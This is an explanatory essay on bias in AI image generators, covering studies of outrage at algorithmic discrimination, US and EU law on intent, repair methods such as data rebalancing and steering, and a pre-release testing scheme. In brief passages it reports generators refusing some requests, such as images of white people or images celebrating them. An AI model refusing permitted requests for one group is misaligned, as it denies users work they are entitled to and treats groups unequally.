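In Knobe's stories, a person makes the decision, but people seem less inclined to see a bad motive when an algorithm discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported eight studies of this, mostly about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Some participants read that a human recruiter had given women lower ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. Participants then answered questions on scales from 0 to 100.

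| Average rating | Algorithm | Human recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Agreement that the discrimination was intended | 54 | 75 |
| Agreement that the recruiter or algorithm was prejudiced | 59 | 75 |
| Agreement that the company was liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

The first three rows come from a study of 770 people and the last from one of 225 men. In the larger study, the difference in outrage was not statistically significant among the first 240 or so participants, so the researchers recruited more. Five further experiments, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, also found less outrage at algorithms. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the difference in outrage was largest for those who said they knew most about AI.

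Praise showed a similar pattern. When the fictional company hired unusually many women, participants rated their praise for it at 51 out of 100 if a human recruiter was the cause and 42 if an algorithm was. A developer whose model happens to produce a welcome mix of people may get little credit for it, as Knobe's results would also suggest.

It isn't clear that people are also less outraged at companies that discriminate through algorithms. In another of the eight studies, Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company. People disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. Before they heard of any discrimination, they rated their outrage at 24 if the company used an algorithm and 11 if it used a recruiter. Afterwards the ratings were 65 and 60, too close to tell apart.

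Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, also surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. Participants assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when it had come from outside. If the same is true of image generators, people may blame a developer less for biased pictures when it uses someone else's text encoder or reward model, although it chose the component and could have tested the result.

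One set of experiments directly contradicts the 2022 finding. In a conference presentation, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so a dispute between rival teams can't explain the difference. People's judgements probably depend on details of the scenario that researchers have not yet identified.

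In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (2026) analysed existing data and ran four experiments on how members of groups protected by discrimination law, such as racial minorities, respond to discriminatory algorithms. These people reacted more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would. Unrepresentative training data or rules based on proxies could create this impression. Blaming the data may therefore fail to calm the people a bias affects most, even when the explanation is true.

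People's judgements of a biased algorithm also depend on what they believe about its programmers. In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm that marked down any application containing the word "women's". Some participants read that its programmers worked for a company run by men and known for treating women badly. Others read that the company was run by women and paid everyone equally. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the algorithm's prejudice at 5.05 and their own outrage at 5.83, compared with 3.79 and 4.96 in the second group.

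It can be reasonable to consider the programmers, since a sexist company is more likely to have built a sexist rule on purpose. But participants learned nothing about how either company had designed the algorithm, so they judged intent by the programmers' reputation, much as many people who saw the Gemini pictures relied on reports about Google's political culture. All of these experiments concern hiring or public services, where people lose jobs or benefits, so the numbers may not apply to pictures. People plausibly judge image generators in the same way, though, because the public usually knows even less about how they work.

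### Accusations and denials of intent

These findings are a reason to distrust confident claims about intent from both critics and developers. Critics who dislike a result are more likely to call it deliberate, and will treat whatever they already believe about the company as confirmation. Developers can make a skew seem less deliberate by attributing it to the algorithm, which draws attention away from the people who chose the reward model or skipped the test.

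One safeguard is to apply the same standard to a skew in either direction. In Hammad and Sowah's audit, DALL·E 3 drew most surgeons as women, and SDXL drew every chief executive as a man. Anyone who takes the first result as proof that OpenAI wanted to exclude men should also take the second as proof that Stability AI wanted to exclude women. And if SDXL's result is excused because the internet is full of male executives, the large majority of women in DALL·E 3's pictures may also have been unintended, a side effect of OpenAI's push for variety.

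Denials need equally careful reading, because a developer that says "we did not intend this" has denied only that it aimed for the result. The statement can be true even if the company saw the skew in its own tests, ignored a warning, or never looked. To find out which, a journalist or regulator can ask when the company first measured the skew in its pictures, who saw the numbers, and what fixing it would have cost at the time.

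## What the law makes of intent

A developer that did not intend a biased picture may have a complete defence to one legal claim and none to another. In the United States, much depends on how someone uses the picture. A stereotyped picture by itself breaks no discrimination law, because drawing every engineer as a man does not deny anyone a job or give one to somebody else. It will also rarely support a claim for negligence, a defective product or deceptive trade. Using the picture in hiring, housing or advertising can break the law, sometimes without any intent to discriminate.

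### Purpose and effect in discrimination law

American courts recognise two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that mentions no group still has a significantly worse effect on one. *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft, gives the example of an employer that requires a high school diploma. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), and courts have also applied it to housing and credit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

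Disparate treatment requires more than foreseeing a bad effect. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a woman challenged Massachusetts's preference for veterans in civil service hiring. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have foreseen the effect on women. The Supreme Court still upheld the law, because a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but courts have also applied its definition to discrimination statutes. By that standard, Tessel's managers had a discriminatory purpose if they picked the reward model to get rid of the women, but not if they only knew the women would disappear.

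A disparate impact claim, by contrast, does not require plaintiffs to find out whether the skew came from captions, a reward model or a hidden instruction. Suppose an engineering firm screens video interviews with a program trained on Tessel's pictures, and the program advances 50 of every 100 men but only 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of a disparate impact. The firm would then have to show that the program is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it did, the women could win by identifying an equally useful alternative that disadvantaged them less and that the firm had refused to adopt.

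A software supplier may also be liable, though the firm is the more obvious defendant. In its comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) cites Mobley v. Workday, in which a man sued the maker of a screening tool after employers that used it rejected him more than a hundred times. A federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed.

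The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. An April 2025 executive order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directs agencies to give enforcement a low priority and the attorney general to repeal or amend the relevant rules for recipients of federal funds, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Justice Department rescinded its own version of those rules in December 2025. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, objects that the order also pushes agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift settlements the agencies have won.

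The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the order applies beyond employment and directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws. But a president can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. They will find it harder without an agency's help, because they need data on the other applicants.

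### Pictures in advertisements

American employment and housing laws also forbid advertisements that indicate a preference for people of a particular race or sex, and the pictures in an advertisement can be evidence of that preference. In Ragin v. New York Times (1991), the plaintiffs complained that for twenty years nearly all the models in the newspaper's housing advertisements had been white, while the few Black models mostly appeared in roles such as doorman or maintenance worker. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead. Its test was whether an advertisement would suggest a racial preference to an ordinary reader, regardless of what the advertiser intended. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim against a Cincinnati newspaper the same year, so the reach of this rule was already uncertain before landlords could use image generators to create the people in their advertisements.

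A landlord who puts twenty generated "happy residents" in a brochure, all of them white, takes a legal risk that a student using the same pictures in a slideshow does not. One picture of a white couple would be weak evidence of a racial preference. The landlord can't use the generator's training data as an excuse, because the ordinary reader sees only the brochure.

The people in an advertisement can also affect who sees it. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022), Kaplan and colleagues ran Facebook ads that differed in the person shown, some with generated faces. Facebook's system showed the ads picturing Black people to more Black users. An employer that illustrates a job ad with generated white men might reach fewer Black applicants without choosing its audience by race.

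Britain's advertising code goes further. Since 2019, it has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. The regulator soon used the rule against a Volkswagen advertisement that showed men as astronauts and an athlete, and a woman sitting beside a pram. A stereotyped picture can break this rule whatever the advertiser intended, and even if nobody loses a job or a home. But the code applies to advertisers, so it would not cover a developer whose generator made the picture for someone else.

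### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in a 1947 case about a barge. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital trains a program to recognise skin cancer on generated pictures that show almost only pale skin. If testing the program on darker skin costs $10,000, and skipping the test creates a 1% chance of $5 million in injuries, then P × L is $50,000 and the hospital should have tested. It makes no difference that nobody wanted the program to fail on darker skin.

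When the only harm comes from a stereotyped picture, the difficulty is the loss, L. Tessel could have counted the people in twenty pictures for almost nothing, but negligence law mainly compensates for physical injury, damaged property and certain financial losses. It seldom covers the offence or exclusion that a picture may cause, so Tessel may have been morally careless without owing anyone compensation.

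Product liability depends even less on the developer's state of mind. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, but the claimant again needs a recognised injury. Courts also hesitate to treat ideas as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed design claims over a chatbot app to proceed after a teenager's suicide, but it distinguished the app's design from the ideas the app expressed. It is unclear whether the mix of people an image generator depicts would count as part of its design or as an idea it expresses.

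A new EU directive treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to its recitals, however, discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

### The order on "woke AI"

The US government has addressed intent most directly as a buyer of AI. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), starts with image generators, citing one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. Its description of diversity, equity and inclusion in AI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could cover almost any attempt to adjust the demographics of the people a model depicts.

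But the order's binding part covers only large language models, which it defines by their ability to produce "natural-language responses". A program that only draws pictures falls outside that definition. The boundary is less clear for a chat model that also draws, or for a language model that rewrites prompts before a separate program draws the picture. The order governs only what federal agencies buy.

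Agencies may buy a language model only if its developer followed two principles. Under "truth-seeking", the model must be truthful when users want facts and must prioritise historical accuracy. This principle doesn't mention intent, so an accidental error could violate it. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A developer could therefore keep a deliberate rule by disclosing it, for example by publishing the instructions it gives the model. A skew that arose as a side effect of a reward model would be hard to call intentional, even if it were larger than the skew from a deliberate rule.

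In December 2025, the budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) covers image tools only loosely. Agencies buying them must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documentation to request. For every language model, agencies must ask for the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report bad outputs. If they need more, they can ask about system prompts, filters, training that affects factual accuracy, and the results of bias tests, including tests on pairs of prompts.

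This guidance, M-26-04, is in force and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records that the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies passed on 11 March 2026. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is especially weak where intent matters, because a vendor has little reason to document an aim that would lose it the sale.

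A proposed contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would be stricter. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the June 2026 version with a March draft. The draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, whereas the June version would require them to "ensure" compliance. The June version also lists ways a developer might introduce ideology, including system prompts, fine-tuning and the selection of training data. Because the list includes data selection, a contractor could no longer assume that nobody had chosen a bias in its data, which makes the data and design explanations harder to separate.

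The government could run unannounced tests under this clause and would have to reveal its methods only if it used the results against the contractor. Such tests can't show why the developer selected its data, so a dispute over intent would still require records of that choice. Like the order, the clause covers language models. Its comment period ended on 3 August 2026.

### Deception and "truthful" outputs

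The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive trade practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the usual test as whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If Tessel advertised "balanced, realistic pictures of every profession" and its generator showed only men as engineers, the advertisement could be deceptive even if Tessel believed it. Without such a promise, a case based on the pictures alone would be much weaker.

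A proposed FTC policy gives deliberate design a larger role. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with the federal ban. The order allowed 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), but the FTC took more than 200 and published its proposal on 1 July 2026. The FTC reported that the vote was 2–0.

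In a proposed policy statement, the FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers outputs towards some other goal. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the steering has to be deliberate but the motive doesn't matter, so a company could be liable whether it was pursuing its own politics, responding to public pressure or obeying a state law. Errors caused by the technology's limits would not count as deception, although false claims about how often they happen might.

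The proposal would clearly cover a hidden rule that put Black soldiers in pictures of the German army of 1943. It is harder to apply to a prompt like "A photo of an engineer", because no single output is the truthful one. IAPP's *Consumers Deserve the Truth About AI Systems* notes that the proposal also recognises that people sometimes want entertainment more than accuracy. Many requests for pictures are of that kind.

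Under the proposal, a developer that left its generator drawing only male engineers could blame the limits of its data, while one that quietly corrected the skew would have steered the outputs on purpose. A reward model falls between these cases, because the developer chose it deliberately, but to produce the pleasing pictures most users want. If the FTC adopted this approach, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to leave a known skew uncorrected.

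Disclosure can protect a company, but Arnold & Porter report that the FTC would want more than a line "buried in terms of service". A paragraph in a system card that few users read would probably not be enough either. A short notice beside the prompt box, saying that the tool varies the people in its pictures when a prompt doesn't describe them, would be more likely to suffice.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has limited legal force. It was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant quoted by News From The States, called its real effect "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer. The ACLU says the proposal offers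 no evidence that people expect AI systems to ignore discrimination law.

The December order did not cancel any state law either. State rules stay in force until a court or Congress says otherwise (ZwillGen, 2025). The order led the Justice Department to set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The main target has been Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. The developer xAI sued over it on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, Secure Privacy reports. Colorado has since replaced the law, but the FTC raises similar objections to the new version in its proposal. Both versions concern decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so an image generator would be relevant mainly if it were used in one of those decisions.

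### Why a deliberate choice may have more protection

Intent usually increases liability, but under the First Amendment it can reduce it. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that the government may not override those choices to produce a better balance of views.

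Justice Barrett joined that opinion and wrote separately about algorithms. She reasoned that if people decide to exclude a certain message and build an algorithm to find and delete it, the algorithm carries out their choice and the First Amendment protects it. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what is hateful. It may be hard to find a person who made the expressive choice in that case, and she left the question open.

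The same distinction could apply to image generators. An employee who writes an instruction to vary the people in pictures has made a choice much like the one in Barrett's first example. A skew that a model learned from millions of captions nobody at the company had examined is further from any human decision. A developer's best answer to a discrimination claim is often that it didn't intend the result, but it would be awkward to say so while also defending the same pictures as free speech, because the best argument for that may be that the result was intended.

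In an earlier case, Claybrooks v. ABC (2012), two Black men sued over the lack of non-white leads on "The Bachelor". A federal court in Tennessee dismissed the case because the First Amendment protected the casting, even if the producers had taken race into account. A developer could argue that choosing who appears in its pictures is like casting. The comparison is imperfect, since a producer casts a particular show, while a developer sets a rule for pictures that users request for their own purposes.

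The ACLU applies Moody to AI developers, arguing that developers' rules about what a model should produce are editorial decisions. The digital rights group EFF (2026) likewise objects that the FTC's proposal would make the agency a judge of which outputs are accurate enough. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strong against a false advertisement, but weaker if the only "statement" is the general impression that an AI tool is helpful.

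Moody has limits as a precedent for image generators. It concerned posts that people had written, the majority did not decide whether feeds that only follow users' behaviour are protected speech, and three justices considered most of its discussion non-binding. An accidental skew might be protected too, because the user who asks for a picture has free-speech rights, and a law dictating which people a picture may show would regulate its content however the picture was produced.

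Calling something an editorial choice does not excuse discrimination in hiring. The ACLU relies on Pittsburgh Press (1973), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against a newspaper that sorted job advertisements into columns for men and women. The newspaper had chosen this arrangement deliberately, but that did not protect it because the advertisements proposed illegal hiring.

### Europe's rules on data

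Article 10 of the EU's AI Act addresses bias by requiring the developers of high-risk systems to use training data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Whether a developer complies with these rules does not depend on its motives. The data must suit the people and the setting the system is meant for, which supplies some of the detail that Chasalow and Levy found missing when people use the word "representative" alone.

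Most image generators do not fall under Article 10, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not image generation in general. A program that generates job advertisements and decides who sees them could qualify, because the list covers placing targeted job advertisements.

Developers of large image generators have some duties under the rules for general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines published in 2025, a text-to-image model can count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The developer of such a model must publish a summary of the training content and keep technical documentation, including how it selected the data and, where applicable, how it looked for identifiable biases. These duties could produce useful evidence for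 the data explanation, but they do not require the data to be representative.

An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for the uses on the list moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

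Developers that sell in both the United States and Europe may have to explain the same change to regulators in both places. Under M-26-04, a US agency can ask a vendor to disclose modifications it made to comply with any other government's rules. If a company rebalances its training data to satisfy Article 10, European regulators may see this as the care the law requires, while a US agency may ask whether the change encoded an ideological judgment.

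## Which repairs work, and whether they must match the cause

Matching the repair to the cause seems natural. A developer with skewed training data should collect new data or rebalance what it has. One whose tests missed a fault should test more widely, and one that wrote a bad rule should change it or at least disclose it. OpenAI took this approach when it reweighted its training pictures to undo the effect of its own filters.

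But some of these repairs don't change the pictures. Wider testing finds faults but doesn't remove them, and a rule produces the same pictures of soldiers whether or not developers disclose it. Developers can also correct a skew at a different stage from the one where it arose.

### Rebalancing the training data

The largest early trial of rebalancing used CLIP, which matches images with text, rather than an image generator. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, each on a billion captioned pictures. They dropped about 10% of the examples so that men and women appeared equally often and a person's occupation no longer predicted their gender.

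They then measured two kinds of bias. One was a general lean towards "man" or "woman" for pictures that gave no evidence of either. This lean depended heavily on the last data used in training, even if that was only the final 10%. A short final round of balanced data was therefore an effective remedy, but a short round of the original data could bring the lean back.

The other was the link between gender and particular occupations, which is closer to what makes a generator draw engineers as men. It changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of whether it came first or last, so a quick correction at the end helped less. If image generators learn in a similar way, a developer that balances its data and then tunes the model on unbalanced pictures could lose part of the benefit.

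Balancing the data from the start reduced the bias but left much of it in place. In one test, a newer model of the same type had to choose whether a picture of a man or a picture of a woman showed a person with a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, its choices split about 69% to 31% without balancing and 65% to 35% with it.

Proxies may explain some of the remaining bias. A model can link pilots with men even if the data contains as many female pilots as male ones, because cockpits look like machinery, which appears with men elsewhere in the data. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced such proxies too, the model's overall gender bias shrank but its links between gender and occupation grew stronger, probably because the data could not meet all the balancing conditions at once. They concluded that developers should combine balancing with other repairs.

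### Steering a biased model

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) steered the model as it generated each picture, without changing the training data or the model itself. As the model removed noise, their system pushed the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, in effect choosing the direction by coin toss. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations.

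Before the repair, the generated pictures were more skewed than the training pictures for 56% of the occupations, about equally skewed for 22% and less skewed for the other 22%. Steering helped in all three situations. The median share of women moved to within four percentage points of an even split, both in occupations that had leaned male and in those that had leaned female. Some occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was difficult because the word also means a machine.

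This is strong evidence that a repair doesn't have to match the cause, because the system corrected the typical skew without anyone knowing how much of it came from the data. But the system steered every picture regardless of the prompt and left the model itself as skewed as before. Smith and colleagues call repairs that add words to prompts a "superficial patch" for the same reason.

Their survey also compares the trade-offs. Editing prompts takes little computing power and works on products whose inner workings are secret. Steering makes each picture take longer to generate. Retraining part of the model changes the model itself, but it takes more computing power and doesn't always work. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that retraining worked well for gender and race but poorly for age.

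### Newer trials and their contradictions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, compared several repairs on two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Their own method, FairFlow, adjusts only the few layers of the network where traits such as gender become attached to the person in the picture, and only in the early steps of generation. They tested 100 occupations with six pictures per prompt and scored the balance as

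F = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

where pᵢ is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. An even split scores 1 and a single group scores 0. With two genders, a 70–30 split scores 0.6.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3. Image quality comes from the gender test, and a higher score is better.

| Repair | What it changes | Gender balance | Race balance | Image quality | Added seconds |
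|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.75 | – |
| Fair Diffusion's instructions | Prompt | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 6.0 |
| Weak Guidance | Embedding | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| FairImagen | Embedding | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| BiasNeuron | Model, by retraining | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.74 | Not measured |
| FairFlow | A few layers during generation | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

With so few pictures per prompt, even a generator that chose between men and women at random would score well below 1. It would average only about 0.69 if the researchers scored each prompt separately, so FairFlow's 0.60 is better than it looks.

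The ranking of the other repairs depended on the model. Fair Diffusion's instructions balanced gender best on Stable Diffusion 3 but badly damaged the pictures. They did no such damage on FLUX, but their gender score was only 0.24, half that of Weak Guidance. FairFlow did well on both models, though its developers ran the comparison and adjusted its strength for each model. They also used DeepFace to label the people, and its errors with women's faces could have distorted all the scores.

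FairImagen's results are even harder to reconcile. *FairImagen* (2025) reports that the method raised the gender score from 0.17 to 0.56 in its developers' own test on Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues, using the same model and formula, found that it raised the score only from 0.11 to 0.17. A company choosing a repair would reach opposite conclusions from the two papers. Smith and colleagues blame such problems on the lack of a standard test, and want one that measures bias reduction together with picture quality, faithfulness to the prompt, performance on unfamiliar subjects and side effects.

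Repairs can have large side effects. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people labelled the pictures by hand, which avoids the errors of automatic labels. A repair meant to balance the gender of nurses overshot, cutting the share of women from 99.5% to 13%. It also made a third of the nurses look elderly, when almost none had before. Every repair in the trial shifted some trait it was not meant to change, a risk that Luo and colleagues had also warned about.

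Other repairs seem to leave unrelated pictures largely unchanged. *LightFair* (2025) describes retraining the text encoder of two older versions of Stable Diffusion and testing them on 16 users' prompts about subjects such as tigers, roses and Taylor Swift. The pictures were almost identical to the originals, which is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the developers relied on their own inspection of so few prompts.

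### Repairs that depend on the prompt

The repair that balanced people best in the FairImagen test was also the least historically accurate. The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each group and used the prompts equally often, which raised the gender score to 0.73. Adding a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised it only to 0.29, so naming the people to show worked much better than stating the goal. But naming them also put women in pictures of "a middle ages blacksmith", where the researchers expected men. FairImagen's gentler change to the embedding kept the blacksmiths mostly male.

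In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built a test for both kinds of failure. They generated 100 pictures for each of 60 prompts: 20 that leave the person's group open, such as "ceo", 20 that fix the gender, such as "pope", and 20 that fix the race, such as "samurai". Precision is the share of the groups shown that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct groups that appear. A generator that draws only men for "ceo" has a precision of 100%, because men are a correct answer, but a recall of 50%, because women are missing.

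Most generators had high precision and low recall. Random steering, like that in the 2023 trial, improved recall but also changed people whose group the prompt had specified. The best results came from having a language model complete a sentence several times about which genders and races fit each prompt, and keeping the majority answer. The system then wrote suitable traits into the prompt. This method beat random steering and the untreated generator on both precision and recall. It resembles the fix that Wan and colleagues tested, but relies on the language model's existing knowledge instead of looking up facts.

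These results weaken the idea that developers must choose between variety and accuracy. A repair at the prompt can improve both if it first checks what the prompt means. But the trial used only 60 prompts, and a language model may be much more accurate about popes than about an obscure regiment. FairFlow is meant for prompts that leave the group open, so a product using it would still need a way to recognise prompts that don't.

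### Letting users and communities decide

All these repairs leave the developer to decide who should appear. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried giving users several interpretations of their prompt and letting them choose. The paper calls this interface "agonistic", after a political theory that treats conflict over meaning as a normal part of democracy.

When someone enters a prompt, the system finds related Wikipedia pages and uses the number of edits per editor to rank how disputed they seem. A language model then uses the most disputed pages to write descriptions that challenge common assumptions about the subject, each with a reason and a source. The user picks a description before seeing any pictures.

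The researchers asked 29 people to make collages of a human subject with the agonistic interface and three others. Of the others, one sent the prompt unchanged, one suggested more attractive wording, and one automatically added diversity using instructions reportedly taken from DALL·E. Participants explained their choices aloud. With the agonistic interface, they described 21% of the pictures they added as expanding their original idea, compared with 3% to 8% for the others. They also gave diversity as a reason for 48% of their choices with the agonistic interface, compared with 28% with the one that added diversity automatically.

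People therefore seemed more willing to accept variety when they had chosen it and could see a reason for it. The interface also works well when people disagree about what a picture should show. Someone designing a poster for the musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of colour play the Founding Fathers, may want pictures that would be wrong in a textbook. However, the study measured users' reflection, not the accuracy or balance of the pictures. Someone who needs one picture for a slide may not want to read about controversies first, and when software requests thousands of pictures, there is no user to read about them.

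Another approach lets the people in the pictures decide how they are shown. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes reward models trained for three groups: people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each community first assembled a library of 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The blind community in Kenya, for example, wanted pictures of blind people in schools and careers.

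The researchers used descriptions from each library to generate about 300 pictures. A leader chosen by the community rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. They tested the model on new prompts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

The community scorers reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. HPSv2, a general reward model, reached only 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17, so the wider public's preferences poorly predicted what these communities wanted. The best existing alternative came closer to the community scorers, and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

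As filters, the scorers kept 69% to 90% of the pictures the leaders had rated good and 20% to 50% of those they had rated bad. The same language model without community training kept nearly everything. If half of a set of pictures were good, and a scorer kept 80% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones, the share of good pictures would rise from 50% to about 70%.

This repair suits a skew that comes from a reward model, because it replaces anonymous raters with the people affected. But it doesn't ensure variety, and one person's ratings represent a whole community. Members of a community can also disagree with each other. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) found this in *Back to the Communities*, when they developed a way to evaluate cultural representation with 59 people from 19 countries. They concluded that members of a culture should do the evaluating, but warned that this takes a lot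 of resources and that cultures keep changing.

### A three-part test before release

A developer can check for both the all-male chief executives and the diverse German soldiers before release, whatever caused them. It should test the complete product, including any prompt rewriting and filters, and set the baseline and acceptable range before looking at the results. Otherwise, as Smith and colleagues warn, it can call any reduction in a skew a success.

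The test begins with unspecified prompts. Suppose the developer decides that between 35% and 65% of pictured engineers should be women, and generates 400 pictures. The margin of error is about 5 points. The model clearly passes if the result is between 40% and 60%, and clearly fails if it is below 30% or above 70%. For any other result, the developer generates more pictures. Testing 20 occupations this way takes 8,000 pictures. The test would have detected the male chief executives in OpenAI's pictures and the mostly female surgeons in DALL·E 3's.

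The developer then tries otherwise identical prompts that each name a different group, such as "a white doctor", "a Black doctor" and "an Asian doctor", and counts refusals and pictures that ignore the request. If the product refuses 30 of 100 requests for one group and 2 of 100 for another, chance is not a plausible explanation. These prompts would have revealed Gemini's tendency not to draw white people. The developer should also check traits the prompt doesn't specify. That would have revealed that the share of women fell when Luo and colleagues added "South Asian" to "tennis player".

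Finally, the developer tests prompts whose setting fixes the group, such as a German soldier of 1943. They should include settings that fix different groups, such as a samurai or a maharani, because a generator that draws everyone as a white man would get the soldier right by accident. Many different prompts are more useful than many pictures of a few famous subjects. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent prompts would be

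0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean result would be good evidence that the rate is lower. Someone with historical knowledge has to set the correct answers, which are not always obvious. A Roman legionary, for example, could come from Syria or North Africa as well as Italy. This part would have caught Gemini's soldiers and Founding Fathers.

A generator can easily pass one part and fail another:

| Product | Unspecified prompts | Group named | Group fixed by the setting |
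|---|---|---|---|
| Draws nearly everyone as a white man by default | Fails | Usually passes | Passes for popes, may fail for maharanis |
| Varies everyone, whatever the prompt | Passes | Fails if it overrides the named group | Fails |
| Varies people only when the prompt leaves the group open, but refuses some groups | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The developer should report precision and recall separately, because a combined score can hide serious errors. In the trial by Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, Adobe's generator Firefly had the best combined score of the untreated products because its high recall made up for its lower precision. But it was also the most likely to add people who didn't fit the prompt, the kind of error that embarrassed Google.

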